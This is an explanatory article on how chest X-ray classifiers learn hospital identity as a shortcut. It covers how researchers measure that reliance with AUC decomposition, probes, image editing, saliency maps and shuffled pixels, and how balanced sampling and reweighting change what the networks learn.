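The effect also depended on which hospital was added. Adding NIH images lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of settings, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC-CXR. For most diseases, the lower the prevalence in the added dataset relative to the original, the worse the result. The prevalence term explains this, because a network that recognises a low-prevalence hospital lowers its scores for every patient there, and the few who have the disease fall below the threshold.

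### Why pneumonia suffers and cardiomegaly gains

Adding a hospital almost always raised worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, but for pneumonia it produced few gains and many large losses. Differences in prevalence between hospitals cannot explain this contrast on their own, because they would have hurt accuracy more for cardiomegaly. The odds of a positive cardiomegaly label are 8 times as high in MIMIC-CXR as in the NIH images, compared with 5.5 times for pneumonia.

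The evidence term may explain this. Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, changes a large, sharp outline, whereas pneumonia may show only as a faint patch that resembles other conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical image of cardiomegaly is 100 times as common with the label as without it, and a typical image of pneumonia only 3 times as common. The evidence terms are then 4.6 and 1.1. Moving between the two hospitals changes the prevalence term by 2.1 for cardiomegaly and 1.7 for pneumonia. The change of hospital can therefore outweigh the image evidence for pneumonia but not for cardiomegaly.

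Compton and colleagues tentatively suggest much the same, that cardiomegaly is easier to predict and so a network relies less on hospital identity. They also mention concept shift, a serious rival explanation for the pneumonia result. If two hospitals apply the pneumonia label to different kinds of images, adding the second hospital's data gives the network contradictory examples, and accuracy can fall without any shortcut. Their experiment does not separate these causes.

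A network may learn a shortcut even when the image contains clear evidence for the correct label. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a task that a network can solve without a shortcut. Each of the 1,000 training examples consisted of 300 numbers. One number, the stable feature, always equalled the label, which was +1 or −1. Another, the shortcut, was +10 or −10 and matched the label's sign in 90% of the examples. The rest were random noise.

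A linear classifier could have solved the task perfectly using the stable feature. Ordinary training instead produced one that classified every training example correctly but got fewer than 40% of test examples right when the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, and training tends towards the one with the smallest weights that still classifies every example by a comfortable margin. Because the shortcut is ten times as large as the stable feature, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut has the same effect as a weight of 1 on the stable feature. The classifier therefore relies on the shortcut, and it fits the 10% of examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label by memorising their noise.

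Puli and colleagues found similar behaviour in neural networks. It is unclear how closely chest X-rays match the artificial task, but the resemblance is worrying because traces of the hospital cover the whole image, while a disease may alter only a small part of it. A classifier may use those traces even when a finding is visible enough to detect without them.

### COVID-19 detection, the extreme case

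When one source supplies all the positive images and another all the negative ones, π_d is 1 at the first and 0 at the second, and the prevalence term becomes infinite. The source then predicts every training label, so the appearance of the lungs adds no further information about those labels.

Images of COVID-19 were scarce early in the pandemic, so many developers combined a small collection of them with an older dataset of patients who could not have had the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this method. Their positives were 408 images of 262 patients, which other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. Their negatives were the 112,120 NIH images.

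The networks did very well on unseen images from these two sources. They lost about half of their predictive performance on Spanish images, where the positives came from a regional COVID-19 collection and the negatives from PadChest.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested possible causes of the gap other than shortcuts. One was concept shift, since images chosen for publication probably show clear signs of COVID-19, while the Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests and might have had normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and when they used simpler networks. As a more direct test of shortcuts, they swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the predictions much more than swapping random patches of the same size.

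The researchers had expected better results from training on the Spanish images, since both collections came from one region and were published by one research team. The networks again did well on test images from their own dataset but poorly on the other dataset. The collections' similar origins did not prevent this, because the positive and negative images still came from separate collections, gathered in different periods and partly at different hospitals.

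Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found an even larger gap after cropping the images to the area around the lungs (*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*). They trained a network to tell apart COVID-19 images from a German hospital and NIH images of other pneumonias. Its AUC was 1.00 on unseen images from those sources and 0.38 on images from new sources.

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing. More often than not, the network rated a patient with another pneumonia as more likely to have COVID-19 than a patient who had it. A network that had learned little about the disease would score about 0.5, so the lower figure suggests that the new COVID-19 images happened to look more like NIH's than the new pneumonia images did. When Ben Ahmed and colleagues took both classes from the same Spanish region instead, the AUC was 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on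 new ones.

Research teams still take images of different diseases from different sources. *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Disease Classification* (2026) takes its normal, pneumonia and cardiomegaly images from the NIH collection, but its COVID-19 and tuberculosis images from two other repositories. A network could identify COVID-19 or tuberculosis largely from image features that reveal which repository the image came from.

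*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) deliberately created the same flaw by taking every malignant image from one dataset and every negative image from another. On a third dataset, two different networks detected more than 99% of the cancers, but their accuracy was only 50.5% and 52.7% because they called nearly every image malignant. The new images apparently all resembled the malignant source, which shifted almost all the predictions towards malignant.

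A milder version of the practice is to add outside cases to a dataset that already has both classes. In mammography, *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) found that adding confirmed cancers from outside collections did not improve screening performance.

Testing on images from new sources exposed the problem in the COVID-19 and breast MRI experiments, but it will not always do so. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. In both of their datasets, the patients' position in the image also differed in much the same way between COVID-19 and other images. If such a feature is also associated with COVID-19 at the new hospital, a network that relies on it will score well there without using information from the lungs.

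## How to measure whether a classifier relies on hospital identity

A classifier relies on hospital identity if its prediction for a patient would change if the X-ray carried another hospital's traces. Hardly any patients have the same X-ray taken at two hospitals on the same day, so researchers have to infer reliance from other measurements, which differ a good deal in what they can show.

### Leave-one-hospital-out testing

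In leave-one-hospital-out testing, researchers train the classifier on all hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. This measures how accurate the classifier is at a new hospital, but it is a poor measure of reliance on hospital identity. The AUC at one hospital depends only on how the classifier ranks that hospital's patients, so shifting all their scores by the same amount doesn't change it.

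The external AUC can also change for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Zech and colleagues point out that a network trained on noisy labels might score higher externally than internally if a physician had picked clear examples for the external test. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital.

### Comparing images from different hospitals

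A test set pooled from several hospitals reveals more, provided the researchers split its AUC into parts. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the decomposition for any grouping of the images. With hospitals as the groups, it is

AUC = Σ ω_gh · AUC_gh

Here g is the hospital of the positive image and h is the hospital of the negative image. AUC_gh is the share of pairs from g and h in which the positive image scores higher, counting ties as half. The weight ω_gh is the share of positives that come from g multiplied by the share of negatives that come from h. The formula is exact because an AUC is a proportion of pairs and every pair belongs to one combination of hospitals.

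For the network that Zech and colleagues trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together, the image counts of the full datasets give approximate weights:

| Positive image from | Negative image from | Weight | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.73 | not reported |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.18 | 0.805 |
| NIH | NIH | 0.07 | 0.733 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.02 | not reported |

Same-hospital pairs contribute about 0.20 to the overall AUC of 0.931, so pairs with one image from each hospital must contribute the other 0.73. If the network ranked every NIH positive above every Mount Sinai negative, those pairs would contribute 0.02, and it would still have to rank Mount Sinai positives above NIH negatives in 98% of pairs. If it ranked only half of the NIH-positive pairs correctly, it would have to do so in 99%.

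The single-hospital networks are a rough control for differences in illness, because neither could have learned how prevalence differs between the two hospitals. By the same calculation, the network trained on NIH alone ranked Mount Sinai positives above NIH negatives in about 80% of pairs, and the one trained on Mount Sinai alone did so in about 90%. Joint training raised this to 98% while the same-hospital AUCs barely changed, which is strong evidence that the network had learned to use hospital identity.

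The most informative pairs, which are also the rarest, consist of an NIH patient with pneumonia and a Mount Sinai patient without it. Ranking these patients by hospital gives the wrong order, so a network that relies heavily on hospital identity should have an AUC below 0.5 on these pairs, while one that ignores it should do roughly as well as on same-hospital pairs. These pairs have a weight of only 0.02 in the pooled AUC, so nearly any AUC on them is compatible with the pooled value of 0.931. The NIH test set contained roughly 270 positive images, enough to estimate the AUC on these pairs directly, but Zech and colleagues did not report it.

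Researchers can also test a classifier on images in which the training link between hospital and diagnosis is reversed. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks to detect cardiomegaly in a mixture of PadChest and NIH images. In training, 90% of the positives came from PadChest and 90% of the negatives from NIH. They swapped the two hospitals in the test set, so in 81% of the pairs of one positive and one negative image, the positive came from NIH and the negative from PadChest. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 when they drew both classes equally from both hospitals in training and testing.

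A classifier that used only the hospital would have scored 0.10 on the reversed test, so these networks still relied heavily on the heart. A similar experiment on pneumonia gave a much worse result. The researchers linked the disease to the direction of the X-ray beam instead of the hospital, and the AUC on the reversed test was 0.20, compared with 0.76 without the link.

Among tests that use unaltered images, reversal is about the most direct test of reliance on a hospital. But it measures what a network learns from an artificially strong link, so the result may not apply to the weaker links in an ordinary pool.

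### Accuracy by hospital and label

Measuring accuracy for each combination of hospital and label applies the same idea at the fixed threshold used for the classifier's decisions. Compton and colleagues did a test of this kind when they compared images that a hospital-only rule gets right with images it gets wrong. This kind of test works best for comparing two networks on the same images. A gap in accuracy between groups of images within one network is harder to interpret.

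Chest drains illustrate the difficulty of measuring what a classifier relies on. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network trained on NIH images had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. The network may have been detecting drains, but the patients who received drains may also have had larger pneumothoraces, which are easier to see.

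The make-up of the test set can also produce performance gaps. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) set one threshold for all CheXpert patients, which wrongly labelled 20% of abnormal images overall, and 23% of those from Black patients, as having no finding. When they resampled the test images so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence, the rate for Black patients fell to 20%. But even after resampling, the network detected a smaller share of effusion cases in Black patients (72%) than in White patients (78%). Such resampling would be just as useful for comparing hospitals, though it can only balance characteristics that the datasets record.

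### Probing within each diagnosis

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some attribute from a network's embeddings. Compton and colleagues used linear probes to identify hospitals. They trained them separately on images with and without the disease, because if prevalence differs between hospitals, a probe trained on all patients together can use the disease to predict the hospital. With Mount Sinai's and NIH's pneumonia rates, for example, the diagnosis alone would identify the hospital with an AUC of 0.67.

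If a disease has prevalence π₁ in one group and π₀ in the other, the diagnosis alone identifies the group with an AUC of ½ + |π₁ − π₀|/2. He and colleagues compare their probes' AUCs to this value in 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. They studied pneumothorax and the presence of a chest tube rather than hospital identity, but the reasoning holds for any attribute with two values. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886.

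They then applied two erasure methods, which alter embeddings to remove information about an attribute. LEACE makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without a tube. Their own variant, TC-LEACE, does this separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. The table gives AUCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a foundation model for chest X-rays. For the tube probes, the researchers used the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network.

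| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, probe on all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, probe within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, a probe could still detect tubes from the embeddings within each diagnosis, where the diagnosis cannot help, with an AUC of 0.771. An auditor who saw only the AUC for all patients, which was below 0.886, might wrongly conclude that the embeddings contained no information about tubes beyond the diagnosis. TC-LEACE also looks clearly worse than LEACE when the probe is tested on all patients, although the two methods leave almost the same amount of information within each diagnosis.

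If a disease is more common at hospital A than at hospital B, a useful disease score will be higher on average at A. A method that forces the two averages to be equal must therefore score patients with the same diagnosis differently depending on their hospital. He and colleagues prove this for linear scores, and it explains why LEACE reduced accuracy so much on pneumothorax. Probes for hospital identity should therefore be run separately for each diagnosis.

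A successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that the classifier uses hospital identity. Glocker and colleagues compare such a probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. One possible next step is to check whether performance differences between groups grow as the probed attribute becomes easier to read, as in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023).

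Another method is to remove the information and see whether disease detection gets worse. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 patient attributes in 230,697 MIMIC-CXR images. They used linear regression to predict each embedding from the attribute, subtracted the prediction, retrained a linear disease classifier and recorded the drop in AUC. Probes identified the patient's sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the disease AUC by less than 0.001. They identified heart failure less accurately (0.774), but removing it lowered the disease AUC by 0.018, the most of any attribute.

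How strongly an attribute was statistically linked to a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. If the same held for hospitals, classifiers would rely most on hospital identity for the findings whose prevalence differs most between hospitals. Part of this relation may come from the method, because Kim and colleagues removed each attribute across all patients at once. When the attribute and the finding are linked, this also removes some of the disease signal, as LEACE did in the Dunedin images. The method also removed only linear information about the attribute, and a small neural network could still identify sex from the altered embeddings with an AUC of 0.97.

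A removal test is more convincing when researchers know what they are removing. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) built a classifier whose decision is an exact sum of contributions from a few groups of features. They planted an artificial shortcut in the training data, and it ended up in a single group. Deleting that group raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on images where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer. Real hospital identity may be harder to isolate, since Compton and colleagues found it spread across the whole embedding.

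### Editing the image

Changing the image while keeping the patient fixed is the test closest to the definition of reliance. DeGrave and colleagues did a simple version of this by swapping markers on X-rays. Image generators now allow much larger changes.

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that adds a finding to an existing X-ray. A user supplies the X-ray and a short text such as "cardiomegaly". The tool adds random noise to the image, then removes it step by step, guided by the text, so that the result resembles an X-ray of the same patient with the new finding. The tool combines an existing image-editing program with RoentGen, a generator trained on MIMIC-CXR, and needed no further training.

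Two readers, a radiologist and a radiology resident, examined 800 edited images. They judged 93% of them realistic and found the requested finding in 89–99% of cases for six of the eight findings. The researchers dropped the other two, emphysema and lung nodules. The readers may have been generous, because they saw no real images for comparison. An enlarged heart also often appeared without being requested, in 35–50% of images for most other findings and in 92% of images edited to show edema (fluid in the lung tissue).

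Cooke and colleagues then took real X-rays without any finding, added one finding to each, and recorded how four public classifiers changed their scores for the other findings. The scores changed in all four. For Ark+, a foundation model trained on six public datasets, adding a lung mass raised the scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. Some increases were legitimate, since edema and an enlarged heart often occur together, so the researchers also compared the scores with what the readers had seen in the edited images. A network trained on NIH images alone showed less of this behaviour than one trained on all four public datasets. Pooling the datasets might explain the difference, but the two training sets also differed in size and patient mix.

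The researchers next trained a DenseNet-121 on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones, most of them edited to show a finding. Its responses to unrelated findings largely disappeared. In some cases they reversed, and the network scored one finding too low when another was present, probably because each edit had added only one. Its AUC on PadChest was higher than that of a public network trained only on real NIH images for five of six findings, including hernia (0.91 versus 0.80) and pneumonia (0.69 versus 0.67). For lung mass it was lower (0.85 versus 0.86).

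After retraining, the network relied less on a shortcut and its accuracy on a new dataset mostly rose, but the experiment does not show that the reduced reliance caused the improvement. Retraining also used far more images, which came from a generator trained on data from a second hospital.

The shortcuts in this study were other diseases, not hospitals. An equivalent test for hospital identity would have to make a Stanford image look as if it came from Alicante without changing what the image shows about the patient. This is harder than adding a mass because the traces of a hospital cover the whole image, and an editing program could easily change signs of disease along with them.

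### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. If it highlights a corner marker instead of the lungs, something is clearly wrong. Many researchers have also assumed that a map centred on the lungs indicates a sound classifier.

Viviano and colleagues set out to confirm this and found evidence against it. They tried several training methods that discourage a network from using anything outside a chosen region. The region was a circle that excluded the image edges in the cardiomegaly experiment, and expert-drawn boxes around the disease in the pneumonia experiment. They measured the overlap between the region and the most influential pixels on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The table gives results on the reversed tests, averaged over ten training runs.

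| Training method | Cardiomegaly AUC | Overlap | Pneumonia AUC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Scramble the pixels outside the region | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Require similar features with and without scrambling | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Penalise influence from outside the region | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |

For pneumonia, the method with the best AUC raised it from 0.20 to 0.68, but its saliency maps overlapped least with the disease, even less than those from ordinary training. For cardiomegaly, the method with the best AUC improved the overlap least, although the AUCs were close together and varied between runs. The link between saliency and generalisation may be stronger in other settings, because these training sets were small and the shifts extreme.

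A saliency map centred on the lungs cannot rule out a hospital shortcut, because contrast and fine texture identify the hospital and both are present inside the lungs. A network that uses lung texture to identify the hospital will also produce such a map. Saliency maps might still help flag individual errors at a new hospital, which *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* examines.

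### Estimating external accuracy from shuffled images

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, propose a way to estimate external accuracy when no external data are available. They train one network normally and another on images whose pixels are in random order, with a new order each time an image appears, so that only the proportions of light and dark remain. Whatever the second network can still predict, they argue, comes mostly from how the hospital acquired the images, and will not transfer. Their estimate is

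external AUC ≈ internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

The table shows their results for chest X-rays, averaged over five findings. Rounding accounts for discrepancies of 0.01.

| Training data | Internal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimate | Actual external AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (CheXpert), 0.76 (NIH) |
| CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (MIMIC-CXR), 0.76 (NIH) |
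| MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.77 (NIH) |
| MIMIC-CXR and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.69 (CheXpert) |

Across these six comparisons, the estimate differed from the actual value by about 0.03 on average, and the internal AUC differed by 0.08. For networks trained on CheXpert alone, however, the internal AUC was more accurate. The study's main result shows a larger advantage for the estimate, with an average error of 0.04 against 0.20 for the internal AUC, but it includes much larger drops in performance for COVID-19 images, CT scans and recordings of lung sounds.

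The shuffled network reached 0.68 with MIMIC-CXR and NIH pooled, higher than with MIMIC-CXR alone. This fits the idea that a network can learn each hospital's prevalence from the brightness of its images.

This method is a limited measure of reliance because it tests what a network could learn from brightness alone, which may differ from what the normal network learned. Shuffling pixels also destroys much of the hospital signal, as Dack and Dai showed, so a network that recognises hospitals by texture could rely heavily on hospital identity with little effect on the shuffled AUC. In addition, some brightness differences are medically relevant. Ong Ly and colleagues give the example of obesity, which changes the brightness of an X-ray and raises the risk of an enlarged heart.

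### Other ways to raise the external AUC

A higher external AUC does not by itself show that a classifier relies less on hospital identity. The classifier may have become better at detecting disease in the lungs because it was trained on more cases or more varied images. The gain may also be due to chance, particularly when the external hospital has few positive images or each method was trained only once.

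In an invented example, a classifier's score is the sum of a lung part and a hospital part. The lung part is one unit higher on average in patients with the disease, with a standard deviation of one unit in each group. The hospital part is one unit higher for images that resemble those from training hospital A. Half of the images at the new hospital do, whether or not the patient has the disease. The external AUC is then 0.74. Removing the hospital part raises it only to 0.76, while keeping the hospital part and increasing the average lung difference to 1.5 units raises it to 0.83. Choosing between these two changes by external AUC would therefore favour the network that still uses the hospital shortcut in full.

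## What balanced sampling changes in training, and what it leaves alone

Researchers use "balancing" for several procedures that make some images count more in training than others. These procedures group images by hospital, by label, or by both. The grouping matters because a classifier can use hospital identity as a shortcut only while the disease is more common at one hospital than at another, and a procedure that ignores either the hospital or the label can't remove that difference.

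### Four procedures

Suppose K hospitals supply n images in total, n_d of them from hospital d, and a network is trained on batches of B images to detect one finding. Let R_d be the network's average loss on the images from hospital d.

Random batching ignores both hospital and label:

1. Merge the datasets and shuffle the images.
2. Take the next B images.
3. Average their losses, update the network and go back to step 2.

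A hospital with twice as many images supplies twice as many per batch on average. In expectation, the network therefore minimises

Σ_d (n_d/n) R_d

When datasets are sampled in proportion to their size, training minimises the average loss over the whole pool, as in ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *CURE* (2026), a method for training report-writing networks on several chest X-ray datasets, describes this sampling as standard practice.

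Domain-balanced sampling uses the hospital but ignores the label:

1. Keep a separate shuffled list of images for each hospital.
2. Take B/K images from each list, starting a list again when it runs out.
3. Average the losses within each hospital, average the results across hospitals, and update the network.

Every hospital now has the same influence, whatever its size:

Σ_d (1/K) R_d

Tetteh and colleagues add up the hospitals' losses instead of averaging them. This multiplies the objective by K but does not move its minimum.

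Class balancing uses the label but ignores the hospital:

1. Divide the pooled images into a positive list and a negative list.
2. Take B/2 images from each.
3. Average their losses and update the network.

The objective is ½R₊ + ½R₋, where R₊ and R₋ are the average losses on all positive and all negative images.

Prevalence-balanced sampling uses both. For two hospitals, Compton and colleagues do it by undersampling, which means discarding images:

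1. Find the hospital with the higher prevalence, π_max.
2. At the other hospital, keep every positive image and discard negatives at random until the prevalence there is also π_max.
3. Merge the remaining images and train with random batching.

If m_d of the m remaining images come from hospital d, the objective is

Σ_d (m_d/m) [ π_max R_d,1 + (1 − π_max) R_d,0 ]

where R_d,1 and R_d,0 are the average losses on that hospital's positive and negative images. Random batching has the same form, except that each hospital's own prevalence π_d takes the place of π_max.

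### Datasets of equal size

When all datasets have the same number of images, n_d/n equals 1/K, so random batching and domain-balanced sampling minimise the same objective. They differ only in how much the mix of datasets varies from batch to batch. With two equally large hospitals and batches of 64, domain-balanced sampling always takes 32 images from each. Random batching takes 32 from each on average, and between 24 and 40 in about 97% of batches. The chance that all 64 come from the same hospital is about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸.

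This variation adds some noise to training. If images from the two hospitals push the network's weights in different directions, a batch with 40 images from one hospital moves the weights in that hospital's direction, and a later batch moves them back. Domain-balanced sampling removes this noise, but not the noise from the random choice of patients within each hospital. A DenseNet-121 also rescales its internal signals using averages over the current batch, so the mix of hospitals can affect how it processes each image during training. Either effect could change the trained network without changing the objective. Tetteh and colleagues used datasets of equal size, so a difference in objective cannot explain the higher AUC they reported.

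The two procedures are easy to confuse in the literature on domain generalisation, which studies how to train networks for domains they have never seen. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) define ERM as minimising the average loss over all samples, but they fill each batch with 32 images from each domain. When the datasets differ in size, this minimises the domain-balanced objective instead. A baseline that a paper calls ERM may therefore already use domain-balanced sampling.

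### Effusion in CheXpert and PadChest

The frontal images that Compton and colleagues used include about 192,000 from CheXpert, 40.28% of them with an effusion label, and 100,000 from PadChest, 5.99% of them with one. That makes about 77,300 positives and 114,700 negatives from CheXpert, and 6,000 positives and 94,000 negatives from PadChest. The table shows what share of the training images each of these four groups supplies under each procedure.

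| | Random batching | Domain-balanced | Class-balanced | Prevalence-balanced (undersampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, effusion | 26.5% | 20.1% | 46.4% | 37.4% |
| CheXpert, no effusion | 39.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% | 55.4% |
| PadChest, effusion | 2.1% | 3.0% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| PadChest, no effusion | 32.2% | 47.0% | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Odds ratio between hospitals | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 1 |
| Hospital-only AUC | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

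The odds ratio is the odds of effusion at CheXpert (0.403/0.597 = 0.674) divided by the odds at PadChest (0.060/0.940 = 0.064). Domain-balanced sampling multiplies a hospital's positives and negatives by the same factor, which cancels out of that hospital's odds. Prevalence therefore stays at 40% at CheXpert and 6% at PadChest, and the prevalence term in the log-odds of disease doesn't change either.

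Class balancing multiplies the odds of a positive label by 2.5 at both hospitals, which raises prevalence to 63% at CheXpert and 14% at PadChest but leaves the ratio between their odds at 10.6. It also raises CheXpert's share of the training images from 66% to 74%, because most of the positives come from there. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, give a general condition under which balancing one variable makes another less balanced in this way.

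Even so, class balancing can raise worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared sampling methods on four benchmarks of photographs and text. Average worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 76.2% with class-balanced sampling, and 78.4% with sampling that balanced every combination of class and shortcut. In the effusion example, class balancing would raise the scores of all images, so more of PadChest's positives would pass a threshold of 0.5. Accuracy on those positives would improve, but the network would use hospital identity as much as before.

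The hospital-only AUC measures the shortcut less reliably than the odds ratio does, because the AUC also depends on how many images each hospital supplies. For effusion, domain balancing raises the AUC from 0.69 to 0.74. In the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, it lowers the AUC from 0.86 to 0.78, although the odds ratio between Mount Sinai and NIH stays at 43.

The AUC changes in different directions because the dataset with more disease is the larger of the pair for effusion (CheXpert) but the smaller for pneumonia (Mount Sinai). Giving Mount Sinai half of each batch adds many more of its negative images. Ranking by hospital places those images too high, so the AUC falls.

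Domain-balanced sampling makes recognising the hospital a slightly more useful shortcut for both pneumonia and effusion. For pneumonia, predicting each hospital's own prevalence, instead of one rate for all images, lowers the average loss by 0.107 under random batching and by 0.113 under domain-balanced sampling. For effusion, the reduction rises from 0.077 to 0.090. Under prevalence balancing, the reduction is zero for both.

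Because an X-ray identifies its hospital almost perfectly, the ideal classifier is also the same under random batching and domain-balanced sampling. For an image from CheXpert, the best prediction is the probability of effusion given that image at CheXpert, which does not depend on how many PadChest images are in the batch. This is a case of covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) explains that reweighting the inputs is unnecessary if the model can represent the true relationship. According to *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a model too simple to fit all inputs well can still benefit from reweighting, because the weights determine where it fits best. A real network has limited data and training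 time, so domain balancing may well change what it learns, but using the hospital to predict the label still lowers its training loss. In the constructed cohorts of Zech and colleagues, the two hospitals were equal in size, yet the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia whenever it was more common at one of them.

### Keeping a large dataset from dominating

Domain balancing has a different and legitimate purpose, which is to stop the largest dataset from dominating training. Suppose a developer pools the 112,120 NIH images with the 3,807 from Indiana. Under random batching, a batch of 64 contains about two Indiana images. In the training objective, lowering the average loss at NIH by 0.01 offsets a rise of 0.29 at Indiana. If Indiana's images have unusual contrast, learning to read them would do little to lower the overall loss. With domain-balanced sampling, the same change in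 average loss counts equally at either hospital.

This could also help at a third hospital, which may resemble Indiana more than NIH. Nobody knows in advance which training hospital a new hospital will resemble, and the size of a public dataset is a poor guide to that.

The drawback is repetition. Each Indiana image would appear 29 times as often as each NIH image, so the network might memorise the Indiana images instead of learning from them. Developers in other fields use a compromise. *Déjà View* (2026), which reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs, trains on 29 datasets with between about 10,000 and 11.8 million images. It draws from dataset i with probability

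p_i = N_i^α / Σ_j N_j^α

where N_i is the number of images in the dataset and α = 0.5. Setting α to 1 gives random batching, and setting it to 0 gives domain-balanced sampling. With α = 0.5, Indiana would supply 16% of the images in the example, and each would appear about five times as often as an NIH image. *MedVision* (2025) uses an equivalent formula to mix medical imaging tasks, one of which would otherwise take up about 91% of the training samples.

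Every version of this rule depends only on dataset size, so changing α does not change the prevalence at each hospital.

### The price of undersampling

Matching CheXpert's effusion prevalence requires 1.48 negatives for each positive in PadChest. With 5,990 positives, only about 8,900 of PadChest's 94,000 negatives can stay, so balanced sampling discards more than 85,000 images. These all come from healthy patients at one hospital, and the network learns from such images how normal chests vary there.

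Lowering CheXpert's prevalence to 5.99% instead would be worse, because it would discard about 70,000 of its 77,300 positives, and positive images are usually harder to obtain. Some researchers use a stricter rule and cut every combination of hospital and label to the size of the smallest, which here would leave four groups of 5,990 images, or 8% of the pool. The rule of Compton and colleagues keeps 71%, because it requires only equal prevalence at the two hospitals, not a prevalence of one half.

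Undersampling also makes the datasets more unequal in size, leaving PadChest with only 7% of the training images. A developer could offset this by adding domain-balanced sampling, because drawing equally from both datasets would leave their prevalences equal. But each remaining PadChest image would then appear about 13 times as often as each CheXpert image, which increases the risk that the model memorises the PadChest images.

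Training on 40% effusion at both hospitals also makes the predicted probabilities much too high for PadChest's actual patients, just as training on CheXpert alone would. A developer who knows the true prevalence can correct this by subtracting 2.36, the natural logarithm of 10.6, from the predicted log-odds for each PadChest image.

### Weights instead of discarded images

Weights can equalise prevalence without discarding anything. An image with label y from hospital d gets the weight

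w(y, d) = P(y) / P(y | d)

where P(y) is the share of label y in the whole pool and P(y | d) is its share at hospital d. Puli and colleagues derive this weight for any feature whose link with the label may change, and the formula that Schrouff and colleagues give, P(y)P(d)/P(y, d), is the same thing written differently. In the effusion example, 28.5% of the pooled images are positive, which gives four weights:

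| Group | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, effusion | 77,300 | 0.71 | 54,800 |
| CheXpert, no effusion | 114,700 | 1.20 | 137,200 |
| PadChest, effusion | 6,000 | 4.76 | 28,500 |
| PadChest, no effusion | 94,000 | 0.76 | 71,500 |

After weighting, effusion has a prevalence of 28.5% at both hospitals, and each hospital keeps its original total of 192,000 or 100,000. The objective becomes

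Σ_d (n_d/n) [ P(1) R_d,1 + P(0) R_d,0 ]

Dividing each weight by K·n_d/n would also give the hospitals equal influence.

Prevalence balancing is impossible if a hospital has no positive images, because P(1 | d) is then zero and the weight for a positive image in the same formula is undefined. No choice of weights could therefore have separated the disease from the source in the early COVID-19 datasets.

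A developer can multiply each image's loss by its weight or draw images with probability proportional to their weights. The two methods are equivalent in expectation. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that papers name them inconsistently. It uses "upsampling" for changing how often each image is drawn, which Idrissi and colleagues call "reweighting".

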